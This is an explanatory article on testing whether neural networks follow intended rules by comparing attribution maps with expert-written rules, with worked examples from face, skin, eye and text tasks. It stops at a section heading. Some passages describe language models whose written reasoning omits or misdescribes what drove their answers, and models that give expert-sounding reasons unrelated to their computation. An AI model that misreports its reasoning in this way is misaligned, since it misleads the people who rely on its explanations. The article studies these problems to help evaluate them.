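# Checking a neural network's reasoning by comparing its internal evidence with human-written rules

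## What the check compares and what it is meant to show

A neural network can give correct answers for reasons its designers did not intend. One way to look for this is to write down the rule the network should follow, measure which parts of the input or which internal variables its output depends on, and score how well the two agree. Researchers have applied the check to photographs, medical scans, written reviews and invented legal cases.

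Most people would say they look at the mouth to tell whether someone in a photograph is smiling. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained a network to sort photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling, using photographs in which black-haired people smiled far more often than blond people. The network labelled 93.6% of similarly skewed test photographs correctly, but the researchers estimated that the feature that mattered most to its output was never in the mouth region. Hair colour predicted smiling well enough in that collection for the network to classify the photographs without using the mouth.

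### Why accuracy is not enough

A trained network is a large arithmetic function. Its units sit in layers, each unit passes a number to the next layer over weighted links, and the last layer gives the answer. For a photograph, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels. Training requires examples with known answers. A program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this until the outputs are close enough. Nobody writes in any rules about mouths. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, an early study of networks on legal problems, saw this as the method's attraction, because nobody has to understand the domain as long as classified examples exist. The drawback is that the trained network contains no rules for a person to read.

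Good test results do not show which rule a network uses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules give the right answer: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The usual test cannot distinguish these rules, because its pictures come from the same source as the training set and all three rules pass. The network had learned to go by position, and when the researchers changed where the shapes appeared, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

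Position was a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature or pattern that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the designers meant the network to use. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia. Shortcuts can also be less visible. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) recount the case of a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of *lower* risk in pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did have better outcomes because they had received better care, but it would have been dangerous to use that pattern to decide who needs treatment.

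Two networks can also be equally accurate while relying on different evidence. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, fitted several image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Several reached about 80% of the best score that noise in the human ratings allows, but estimates of which image regions mattered agreed only weakly across network designs. Some of that disagreement may come from the estimation methods, but similar performance clearly did not ensure that the networks based their predictions on the same evidence.

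### Rules, evidence and concepts

A *rule* is a human-written statement of which features should decide the output and how they should combine. "The mouth decides" is a very thin one. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, give a fuller rule for recognising a green metallic sweat bee:

green head and thorax ∧ pollen on the hind legs ∧ ¬fuzzy body ∧ ¬dense hair on the hind legs

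where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each of the four properties is a *concept*, a human-named property that a network represents or that people train it to predict.

The *internal evidence* is the set of input features or internal variables that the network's output depends on, as estimated by some method. The most common form is an *attribution map*, which scores each input feature's importance to one output. Papers on images often call this a "saliency map". The *rule region* is the part of the input that the rule names as relevant in a given case, and the *agreement score* is a number that measures how closely the internal evidence matches that region.

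### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution map is an explanation of a network's output. Its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what determines that output, and its *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. The two are easy to confuse, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider dangerous in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the network may be the worst case. Faithfulness also matters to lenders, because US law requires them to state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that those reasons have to reflect the real basis of the decision.

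An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted content words more and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering provide a current example. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this text can omit factors that affected the answer, and shows how text can drive a computation and still mislead a reader. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each term after the first can be calculated from the earlier ones. A program could store every term with ten added and subtract the ten before each use. It would reach 42 correctly,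 but anyone reading its notes would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead of the actual terms.

This distinction matters for the check because a human-written rule expresses what people expect. On its own, comparing an attribution map with such a rule therefore measures something close to plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or human labels, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the network. For example, a map of the smile classifier that highlights the hair explains smiling poorly, but it may show very accurately what the network relies on. The agreement score is therefore informative about the network only to the extent that there are separate reasons to think the map is faithful.

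### The chain of inference

The check has four steps, each of which needs an assumption. People translate a human-written rule into expected evidence, a method estimates the evidence the network uses, a formula compares the two, and somebody draws a conclusion about the network's reasoning.

Translating a rule into expected evidence assumes that the evidence captures the rule. For the smile classifier, Bang and colleagues drew a region around the mouth, but they concede that cheeks and eyes also show a smile. A network that used the eyes would score badly even though its evidence was relevant. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people turn to machine learning. A written rule for such a problem will therefore usually be incomplete.

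Estimation assumes that the attribution map is faithful. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with assumptions of its own. The proxies can conflict. Write s(x) for the probability that a network gives its chosen class on a text x, and R for the words that an explanation picks out as important. Two common tests are

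sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency (the chosen words are enough by themselves) and high comprehensiveness (the network needs them). Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough to hold the network's probability for "positive" at 0.95. An explanation that names only "superb" has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is a failure, even though both tests are working correctly. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which test to use. That choice has to depend on what the explanation is for.

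The comparison assumes that the score reflects how well the network's evidence matches the expected evidence, not the settings used to compute it. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) lists those settings as C = (e, g, m, v, τ). The attribution method is e, and g is the form of the expected evidence, since the same object can be marked as a filled region, an outline, a box or a point. The metric is m, v records whether it uses the full range of importance values or only a set of features above a cut-off, and τ is that cut-off. In the paper's experiments on synthetic shapes and medical scans, the results depended on how these choices combined, so a score means little without its settings.

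The last step assumes that agreement with the rule region shows reliance on the right reasons. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, give cause for doubt. They trained brain-scan classifiers for three tumour types, some in the ordinary way and some with an extra training term that keeps attribution maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra term, the most important pixel lay inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. The researchers then altered the scans to see which pixels the output depended on:

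| Test of faithfulness | Ordinary training | With the extra term | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the important pixels first | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Removing the important pixels first | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Removing whole regions in order of importance | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

One test improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, and the differences are no larger than the spread between its data splits, so it cannot show that agreement and faithfulness generally diverge. It does show that a rise in agreement cannot replace measuring faithfulness. The dataset also has a documented flaw, since earlier work had predicted tumour type from parts of the scans outside the tumour.

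These assumptions also make low scores ambiguous, because a badly drawn region, an unfaithful map or an unsuitable cut-off can produce a low score even when the network is not at fault.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The network follows the rule" can mean several things, which need different evidence. The weakest version is a *feature claim*, which says that the network uses the features named in the rule. In the bee example, this means the network's output depends on body colour, pollen and the two kinds of hair.

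A *combination claim* adds that the network combines those features as the rule says. Making the green bee fuzzy should change the label, however green it is. A network can satisfy the feature claim but not the combination claim. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a good feature for recognising animals, but these networks rely almost entirely on it and largely ignore shape. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) test how features combine by building cases in which all but one of a legal rule's conditions are guaranteed to hold, so the remaining condition alone decides the answer.

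The strongest version is a *step claim*, which says that the network's internal steps match the steps of the rule. This means that an internal variable stands for "fuzzy body" and the network uses it where the rule does. Correct outputs for every combination of features would not establish this, since a network could in principle produce them from something like a lookup table, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the main method, the interchange intervention. Researchers record an internal state while the network processes one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts. If it does so every time, the rule is an exact high-level description of the network. If not, the success rate measures how closely the rule approximates the network. *Causal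 Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal theory, including the case where one variable of the rule is spread over many units of the network.

A score based on regions addresses only the feature claim, and only part of it. Mirhaji and colleagues explain that a highlighted region can contain several attributes, and the highlight does not show which of them matters, whether its presence or absence counts, or how it interacts with the others. Bang and colleagues describe a network that recognises apples from the apple's pixels but uses only their colour, because every apple in its data is red. Its agreement score could still be excellent. Absent features are even harder to assess, because hair that is missing from a bee has no region in the photograph. To illustrate such conditions, Mirhaji and colleagues have to use pictures of other bees that do have the hair.

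### How the check developed

The idea is older than deep learning. Bench-Capon's networks classified invented claims for a welfare benefit with about 99% accuracy without properly using two of the rule's six conditions. He could tell only because he had written the rule himself. Verheij, in a later commentary, calls the study's lessons about learning rules from cases still valuable, and Steging and colleagues used the study as the starting point for their 2021 experiments. In 2017 Ross and colleagues made the comparison part of training by penalising a network for sensitivity to features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. They called a model "right for the right reasons" only if its learned rules generalise well and conform to expert knowledge.

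Large-scale scoring came in the 2020s. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compared the features important to a network with the features people had marked, case by case, so that analysts could sort and rank whole datasets instead of inspecting a few heat maps by eye. They reasonably treated the reliability of the maps as a separate issue, but any errors in the maps carry over into their scores. Bang and colleagues then averaged such scores over entire datasets to compare nearly 200 image classifiers. By late 2026, Karagoz and colleagues were describing agreement scores as a widespread substitute for expert review. *Saliency-R1* (2026) had already used the alignment of saliency maps as a training reward for models that reason in words about images.

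## Writing the rule in a form that can be compared

Dermatologists examine suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures below the skin surface. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019) reviews one of their standard rules, the seven-point checklist. The checklist has three major criteria, worth 2 points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. Four minor criteria are worth 1 point each: irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches, and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. A total of 3 or more makes the lesion suspicious for melanoma.

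To check whether a network follows this checklist, we first have to turn the checklist into a form that a program can compare with the network's evidence. There are several ways to do this, and each keeps a different part of the rule.

| Form | The checklist in this form | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn region | An outline around the veil and the dots in one photograph | Location | Points, cut-off, absent features |
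| List of variables | The names of the seven criteria | Which findings matter | Points, cut-off, how findings combine |
| Threshold condition | 2 × (major criteria present) + (minor criteria present) ≥ 3 | Points and cut-off | Location, exceptions |
| Logical formula | Two major, or one major and one minor, or three minor | Every combination that counts as suspicious | How far a lesion is above the cut-off |
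| Knowledge graph | Findings linked to "melanoma" by edges marked "major" or "minor" | Relations and their strength | The addition, unless the graph also stores it |
| Criteria in words | "Three points is suspicious, but an unpigmented melanoma may show only its vessels" | Exceptions and reasons | A fixed procedure for deciding what matches |

The formula follows from the smallest combinations of criteria that reach the cut-off: two major (4 points), one major and one minor (3 points), or three minor (3 points). There are 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 of these combinations. For every lesion, the formula gives the same answer as adding up the points, but it treats a lesion with 3 points like one with the maximum of 10.

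A drawn region loses the most information about the rule because it shows where the relevant findings are but not how to combine them. Suppose a lesion has a veil and irregular dots, which together score 3 points, and an annotator outlines both. One network follows the checklist, and another calls every lesion with a veil a melanoma. The attribution maps of both could fall inside the outline. The networks would disagree about a lesion with only a veil, which scores 2 points and falls below the checklist's threshold, but an outline around the veil would still match both maps.

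Outlines also have to change from case to case, since no lesion shows every possible finding. *NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns logical rules about skin disease into short written explanations, includes a step that would help. If a rule contains "exudate or erythema" (fluid or redness) and the patient has only redness, the program keeps "erythema" and deletes the rest. The remaining finding can be outlined in that patient's photograph, although the outline no longer shows that fluid would also have satisfied the rule.

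### Thresholds and strengths: the glaucoma rules in GlaKG

Some rules are about a quantity, which a region can hardly express. Glaucoma, for example, damages the optic nerve and tends to enlarge the cup, a hollow in the middle of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A cup-to-disc ratio of 0.7 or more is a strong sign of the disease, but an outline of the disc could be identical for eyes with ratios of 0.4 and 0.8.

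Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GlaKG*, encode 11 glaucoma rules as records with four parts:

rule = (biomarker, operator, threshold, strength)

The cup rule becomes (cup-to-disc ratio, ≥, 0.7, 3), where strength runs from 1 for weak evidence to 3 for strong. A program tests each record against the measurements for one eye and adds up the strengths of the rules that hold:

chain score = 3 × (strong rules) + 2 × (moderate rules) + (weak rules)

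Some rules exclude each other, so at most eight can hold at once, for a maximum of 18. The program also stores the result as a knowledge graph with nodes for the image, the optic disc, the rim of nerve tissue, other pathology, the diagnosis and the risk level. It draws an edge from the diagnosis to every rule that holds, so a doctor can see which rules held.

The graph keeps information that the total loses. The system missed one glaucoma case among 138 test images, an eye with a ratio of exactly 0.700. Three rules held, giving a score of 9, compared with an average of 15.91 for the cases it caught. Huang and colleagues see the low score as a useful warning that the case is borderline. But three rules can add up to 9 only if all three are strong, so this eye had strong signs and lacked the weaker ones, which the score alone doesn't show. The record would also benefit from a fifth part for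 the direction of the evidence, because one of the 11 rules is a ratio below 0.4, which is typical of a healthy eye, and the published formula adds its strength to the same total.

GlaKG encodes rules but does not check a network against them. Its biomarker values come from AI-written annotations supplied with the dataset, and it averages the rescaled chain score and the output of a separate image classifier with equal weight. It does not measure whether the classifier uses the cup. Huang and colleagues report that the annotations record rim thinning in every glaucoma case and in no healthy one, so the annotations nearly reveal the diagnosis. A check could borrow the rule record, because it specifies which measurement should change the network's output and at what value.

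### Expert features and criteria in words: FIX and T-FIX

Experts can often recognise a meaningful feature but have no threshold for it. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine on six datasets and recorded their knowledge in two ways. For photographs from gallbladder operations, they used organ outlines drawn by surgeons. For maps of matter in the universe, they wrote a scoring function. Cosmologists reason about voids (large empty regions) and clusters (dense spots), so a group of pixels scores well if it is purely one or the other. A scoring function takes less work because nobody has to mark each new map.

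Where outlines exist, the match between a proposed group of pixels g and an expert's outline g* is their overlap divided by their combined area, and each group takes its best match:

match(g) = max over g* of |g ∩ g*| / |g ∪ g*|

Each pixel then gets the average match of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIX score is the average of these values over all pixels, so repeating a perfect group doesn't raise it, but covering new parts of the image does.

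The results show how much such a score depends on the outlines. On the surgery photographs, the best of nine methods scored 0.46, and it was a baseline that put the whole picture into a single group. If one organ fills nearly half the picture, the whole picture matches it fairly well. Several of the other methods cut an image into pieces without using any diagnostic network. FIX therefore measures whether features would make sense to an expert, not whether a network uses them.

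Its successor applies the idea to written explanations. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, cover seven tasks:

- estimating cosmological quantities from maps of matter
- classifying supernovae and other changing objects in the sky
- rating the politeness of messages
- naming the emotion in online comments
- finding safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery
- predicting cardiac arrest from heart recordings
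- predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from emergency records

For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and ten experts then deleted, added and refined entries. One sepsis criterion, for instance, is that being over 65 raises the risk of rapid decline. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged, perhaps because the drafts were good, or perhaps because people edit lightly when given a finished list. It is hard to tell which without lists that experts wrote from scratch.

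A language model splits the explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions, and discards claims that have no basis in the input or don't help explain the prediction. It then groups the remaining claims by the criteria they relate to and scores each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Each claim gets its highest score from any group it belongs to, discarded claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average over all claims. Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk cites a temperature of 102°F, a fast heart rate, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress that the record never mentions. If the temperature and heart rate together fully match a criterion and the other two claims get 0, the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

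The average covers only the claims in the explanation, so leaving out important criteria doesn't lower the score. An explanation with a single well-chosen claim could score 1.

Havaldar and colleagues checked the scorer by hand on 35 explanations. It judged matches with about 92% accuracy, but the annotators had also helped write the paper, and they agreed only moderately on that step (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The team then scored explanations from six language models available in January 2026, prompting each model in four ways. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 on the cosmology and psychology tasks, and from 0.22 to 0.68 on cardiac arrest and sepsis. Scores had no consistent relationship with accuracy. For example, with a plain prompt, GPT-5-mini classified only 19% of the astronomical objects correctly, yet its explanations scored 0.89.

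A high T-FIX score is evidence that the explanation mentions things experts consider relevant, which helps a doctor check the argument, but it is not evidence about how the model reached its answer. The scorer uses the input, the prediction and the explanation, but it never changes the patient's temperature to see whether the prediction changes. A model could respond to some other pattern in the record and still write textbook reasons, just as the notes in Levy and colleagues' Catalan example misdescribe the computation. Havaldar and colleagues rightly treat faithfulness as a separate quality. Their warning that badly aligned explanations may rest on spurious features is plausible, but a test of the text cannot confirm it.

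### Where rules come from and how they fail

The easiest rule to obtain is one that somebody has already drawn for another purpose. Many image collections include bounding boxes, rectangles that show where an object is. A box used as the rule region marks the object's location rather than the reason for its label. Boxes around the green sweat bee and a fuzzy bumblebee each contain the whole insect and some background, so they don't capture the fuzziness that should separate the two.

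More detailed outlines can have the same flaw. Jin and colleagues could not find chest X-rays with both disease labels and anatomical outlines, so they had a pretrained model outline 14 structures, such as the heart and lungs. These outlines show which organ a group of pixels belongs to, but not which signs of disease are in it. A network that responded to a medical tube lying across the lung could match the lung outline closely.

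Experts also disagree about what they see. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists assess the same 200 images. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.35 for the blue-white veil, 0.42 for an atypical pigment network and 0.47 for regression. It was highest for shiny white streaks, at 0.55, and only 0.05 for "structureless brown areas". These figures measure agreement on whether a feature is present, not on where its edges are. If one dermatologist draws the rule regions, low agreement between the network's evidence and those regions may partly reflect that dermatologist's judgment.

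Experts who see the same features can choose among several rules. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* lists the ABCD rule, the Menzies method, the seven-point checklist, the CASH algorithm and "chaos and clues". In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two dermatologists scored each lesion with five different algorithms. *Classifying dermoscopic patterns of naevi in a case-control study of melanoma* (McWhirter, Duffy and colleagues, 2017) found no consensus on the best system for classifying ordinary moles either. A network could therefore follow one established rule and score poorly when compared with another.

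Rules with similar names can also differ. The "revised seven-point checklist" in *Melanoma Skin Cancer* has the same cut-off of 3, but its criteria include itching and a change in size, which a single photograph cannot show. Kato and colleagues call a lesion with 3 points suspicious, whereas *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* equates a score of 3 or more with melanoma and a lower score with a harmless mole. A network trained to predict biopsy results would therefore need a different version of the rule from one trained to predict referrals.

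The rule itself can also be wrong. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, Slowinska, Kaminska-Winciorek and colleagues (2021) applied a seven-point checklist to 109 early melanomas. It flagged 98% of those wider than 5 mm but only 30 of the 50 smaller ones. Kato and colleagues note that atypical vessels are often the only clue to a melanoma without pigment. Those vessels score 2 points, which is below the cut-off, so the checklist would miss such a tumour. A network that caught these cancers would have to depart from the rule, and using the agreement score as a measure of quality would penalise it for correct diagnoses.

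Rules can also be derived from data, as in NeRD, which learns combinations of concepts from annotated skin images. Yang and colleagues warn that choosing concepts only for how well they separate the classes can favour shortcuts with no clinical relevance, and they designed NeRD to avoid this. The danger is greater when the rule is meant to check the network. If both learn from the same images, they can pick up the same shortcut, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

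### Recording alternatives and fixing the rule in advance

When experts disagree, merging their outlines hides the disagreement. Taking the union also produces a larger region, which an attribution map can more easily fall inside. It is better to store each expert's version separately, score the network against each one and report the range of scores. Jin and colleagues left conflicting opinions to future work, while Havaldar and colleagues designed their criteria so that users can swap them to suit a particular expert. Competing rules and regions should also be kept and scored separately. Bang and colleagues, for example, compared smile models with five regions of the face. Each version needs a note of its source, cut-off, intended cases, known exceptions and what its output means.

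The rule should be put in this form before anyone looks at the network's evidence. Suppose the map of a smile classifier falls on the cheeks, and a researcher then extends the mouth region to include them. The score rises even though the network hasn't changed. The new region may well be better, since cheeks do show a smile, but the researcher chose it because it matched the map. The researcher should keep the old score, save the wider region as a new version with the reason for the change, and test that version on photographs that did not influence the change.

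The same applies to the scoring procedure. Havaldar and colleagues revised their scorer's instructions until the experts were satisfied with its output, and the medical tasks needed extra rounds. This is a sensible way to build a measuring tool, but approval from experts who helped adjust it is weaker evidence than approval from independent experts. Huang and colleagues took their glaucoma thresholds from clinical guidelines instead of tuning them to the labels, which makes the thresholds harder to adjust towards a desired result. People planning a check can also write down what would count against the network. The checklist gives a definite prediction for the lesion with a veil and irregular dots. Without the dots, the total falls from 3 to 2, so the lesion should no longer count as suspicious.

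## Extracting the evidence the network uses

Once the rule is fixed, the next step is to estimate what the network relies on. Attribution methods do this by changing the input or calculating the effect of changing it. Each method defines "important" slightly differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method requires assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

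In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for the class we want to explain, and xᵢ is one input feature, such as a pixel.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest estimate is the input gradient:

importance of feature i = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the network's score would respond to a very small change in each pixel. A single backward pass computes this for every pixel. The resulting maps are often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

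Gradients are misleading when the score has levelled off, a condition called saturation. Suppose x measures the strength of the blue-whitish veil on a mole, and the network's score is min(x, 1), which rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. For a mole with x = 2, the gradient is 0, even though the veil produced the whole score.

Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight path from there to the real input:

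IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from x′ to x

With a baseline of 0, the veil's gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method explains why this input scores differently from the baseline.

The credit each pixel gets therefore depends on the baseline. A black baseline makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the network relies on them. Black would be a poor choice for the seven-point checklist, where dark blotches can be a criterion. A grey baseline has the same problem with grey pixels, and a blurred baseline has it with areas that are already smooth.

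### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Image networks often contain layers of filters that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. Each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM takes the grids Aₖ from one late layer, weights each by its average effect on the score, and adds them up:

wₖ = average over the grid of ∂f / ∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

A program then stretches the map to the size of the image. The map shows where the network found patterns that favour the class. Because the formula sets negative values to zero, a place that counts against the class looks the same as an irrelevant one.

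The grid is also coarse. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. The input images are 224 pixels wide, but the Grad-CAM grid is 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Some signs differ only in the bend of one finger, and the maps cannot resolve the boundaries between fingers.

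Occlusion is more direct. It hides a region R and measures the drop in the score:

importance of R = f(x) − f(x with R hidden)

Hiding one region at a time requires a separate run of the network for each region, and it misses redundant evidence. In the film review with "superb" and "wonderful", hiding either word alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. The result also depends on the size of the hidden patch and on what fills it, since a network can also react to a grey square.

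### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP hide many combinations of features. LIME creates random variants of the input, each described by a list z in which zᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is replaced. It runs the network on all of them and fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to variants close to the original:

f(variant z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Each feature's fitted weight is its importance. The weights describe the simple sum that best approximates the network near this input, but the approximation can be poor if the network combines features in a more complicated way.

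SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. If we reveal the features one at a time, feature i gets the change it causes, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

This handles the film review better. If the probability is 0.5 with neither word and 0.95 with either or both, each word gets half of the 0.45 difference.

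Defining v is difficult when features are correlated. The *marginal* version fills in the unknown features with values from other cases, regardless of what is already known. The *conditional* version uses only cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

To see why this matters for the check, suppose a smile classifier uses only hair colour, scoring 1 for black hair and 0 for blond. Suppose also that half the people in the data have black hair, and that exactly those people are smiling. For a smiling, black-haired person, the two versions give:

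| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(hair) | 1 | 1 |
| v(mouth) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(hair and mouth) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to hair | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to mouth | 0 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives the mouth half the credit because the mouth predicts the hair. The network would therefore seem to partly follow the rule "the mouth decides", although it doesn't use the mouth at all. The marginal version avoids that error, but it requires running the network on people with black hair who aren't smiling. No such person appears in the data, and a real network may behave erratically on combinations it has never seen.

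### When the methods disagree

Given such different definitions, it is not surprising that the methods often disagree. A common way to compare two attribution maps is the Spearman rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two maps. It is 1 when the order is the same and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

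Some of this disagreement is harmless, since both columns of the smile table are correct answers to different questions. But a method can also give the wrong answer to its own question. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, trained networks on small logic tasks built from AND, OR and XOR ("exactly one is true"), with some irrelevant inputs added. They applied twelve attribution methods to networks that had classified every held-out case correctly. Every method sometimes ranked an input that was needed for the answer below an irrelevant one. This is discouraging on tasks so simple, although some of these rankings may not be the method's error, because a network can give the right label every time while an irrelevant input still slightly changes its score.

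It can also be hard to choose between methods by testing them. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which examines networks that plan delivery routes, three attribution methods did almost equally well at finding the stops that mattered to a decision, but they highlighted different types of feature. Researchers therefore have to choose and test a method before comparing its map with the rule. Picking whichever map matches the rule best would be the same mistake as redrawing the rule region after seeing the map.

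### Deletion and insertion curves

Looking at the maps is not a sufficient test, because people who see an unexpected map cannot tell whether the explanation or the network is at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations.

A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and tracks the probability the network gives a class, usually its original answer. The deletion score is the area under the curve of that probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the probability falls early and the score is low. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is better. In effect, these tests repeat the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests at many cut-offs.

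Ahmed and Syfullah ran both on 200 images of hand signs, using a blurred image as the baseline. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the cells of each grid individually, and with a random order:

| Order of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

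The Grad-CAM++ maps fit closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little of the background. The Grad-CAM++ maps are less faithful, apparently because the network uses the whole hand. When Ahmed and Syfullah masked each image with its map, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM. This comparison puts compact maps at a disadvantage because they leave less of the image visible, but Grad-CAM also does better on the deletion and insertion tests, which use only each map's ranking of the pixels. A rule based on the fingers alone would probably agree better with the Grad-CAM++ maps, so the less faithful method would get the higher agreement score.

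The random order is an essential control because removing any pixels damages an image. The scores also depend on what replaces the pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. When they blacked out patches of the scan, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347 and a random order had 0.355, which would suggest that the map was almost useless. When they instead left the scan unchanged and excluded the same patches from the network's internal calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

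The "black" in the first test was far outside the range of values in the scans. Both of the test's scores are close to one third, the average we would expect over three classes if the network had lost all information about the image. So the black patches probably disabled the network almost immediately, regardless of their order.

Grey is not necessarily neutral either. *When Explanations Lie*, an online tutorial on chest X-rays, deletes pixels from one image by turning them grey. When pixels were deleted in the order given by the input gradient, the score was 0.998, which means the network remained almost certain of pneumonia while nearly the whole picture turned grey. Occlusion had the best (lowest) score of the five methods, at 0.592, but it had an advantage because it also measured importance by turning patches grey.

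Insertion is also biased because, according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), its starting image is so unlike a real one that the test favours maps that return the network to familiar input in the fewest steps. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are sufficient along the sequence of images tested. It is therefore sensible to try several replacements and report the random order for each.

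### Randomising the weights

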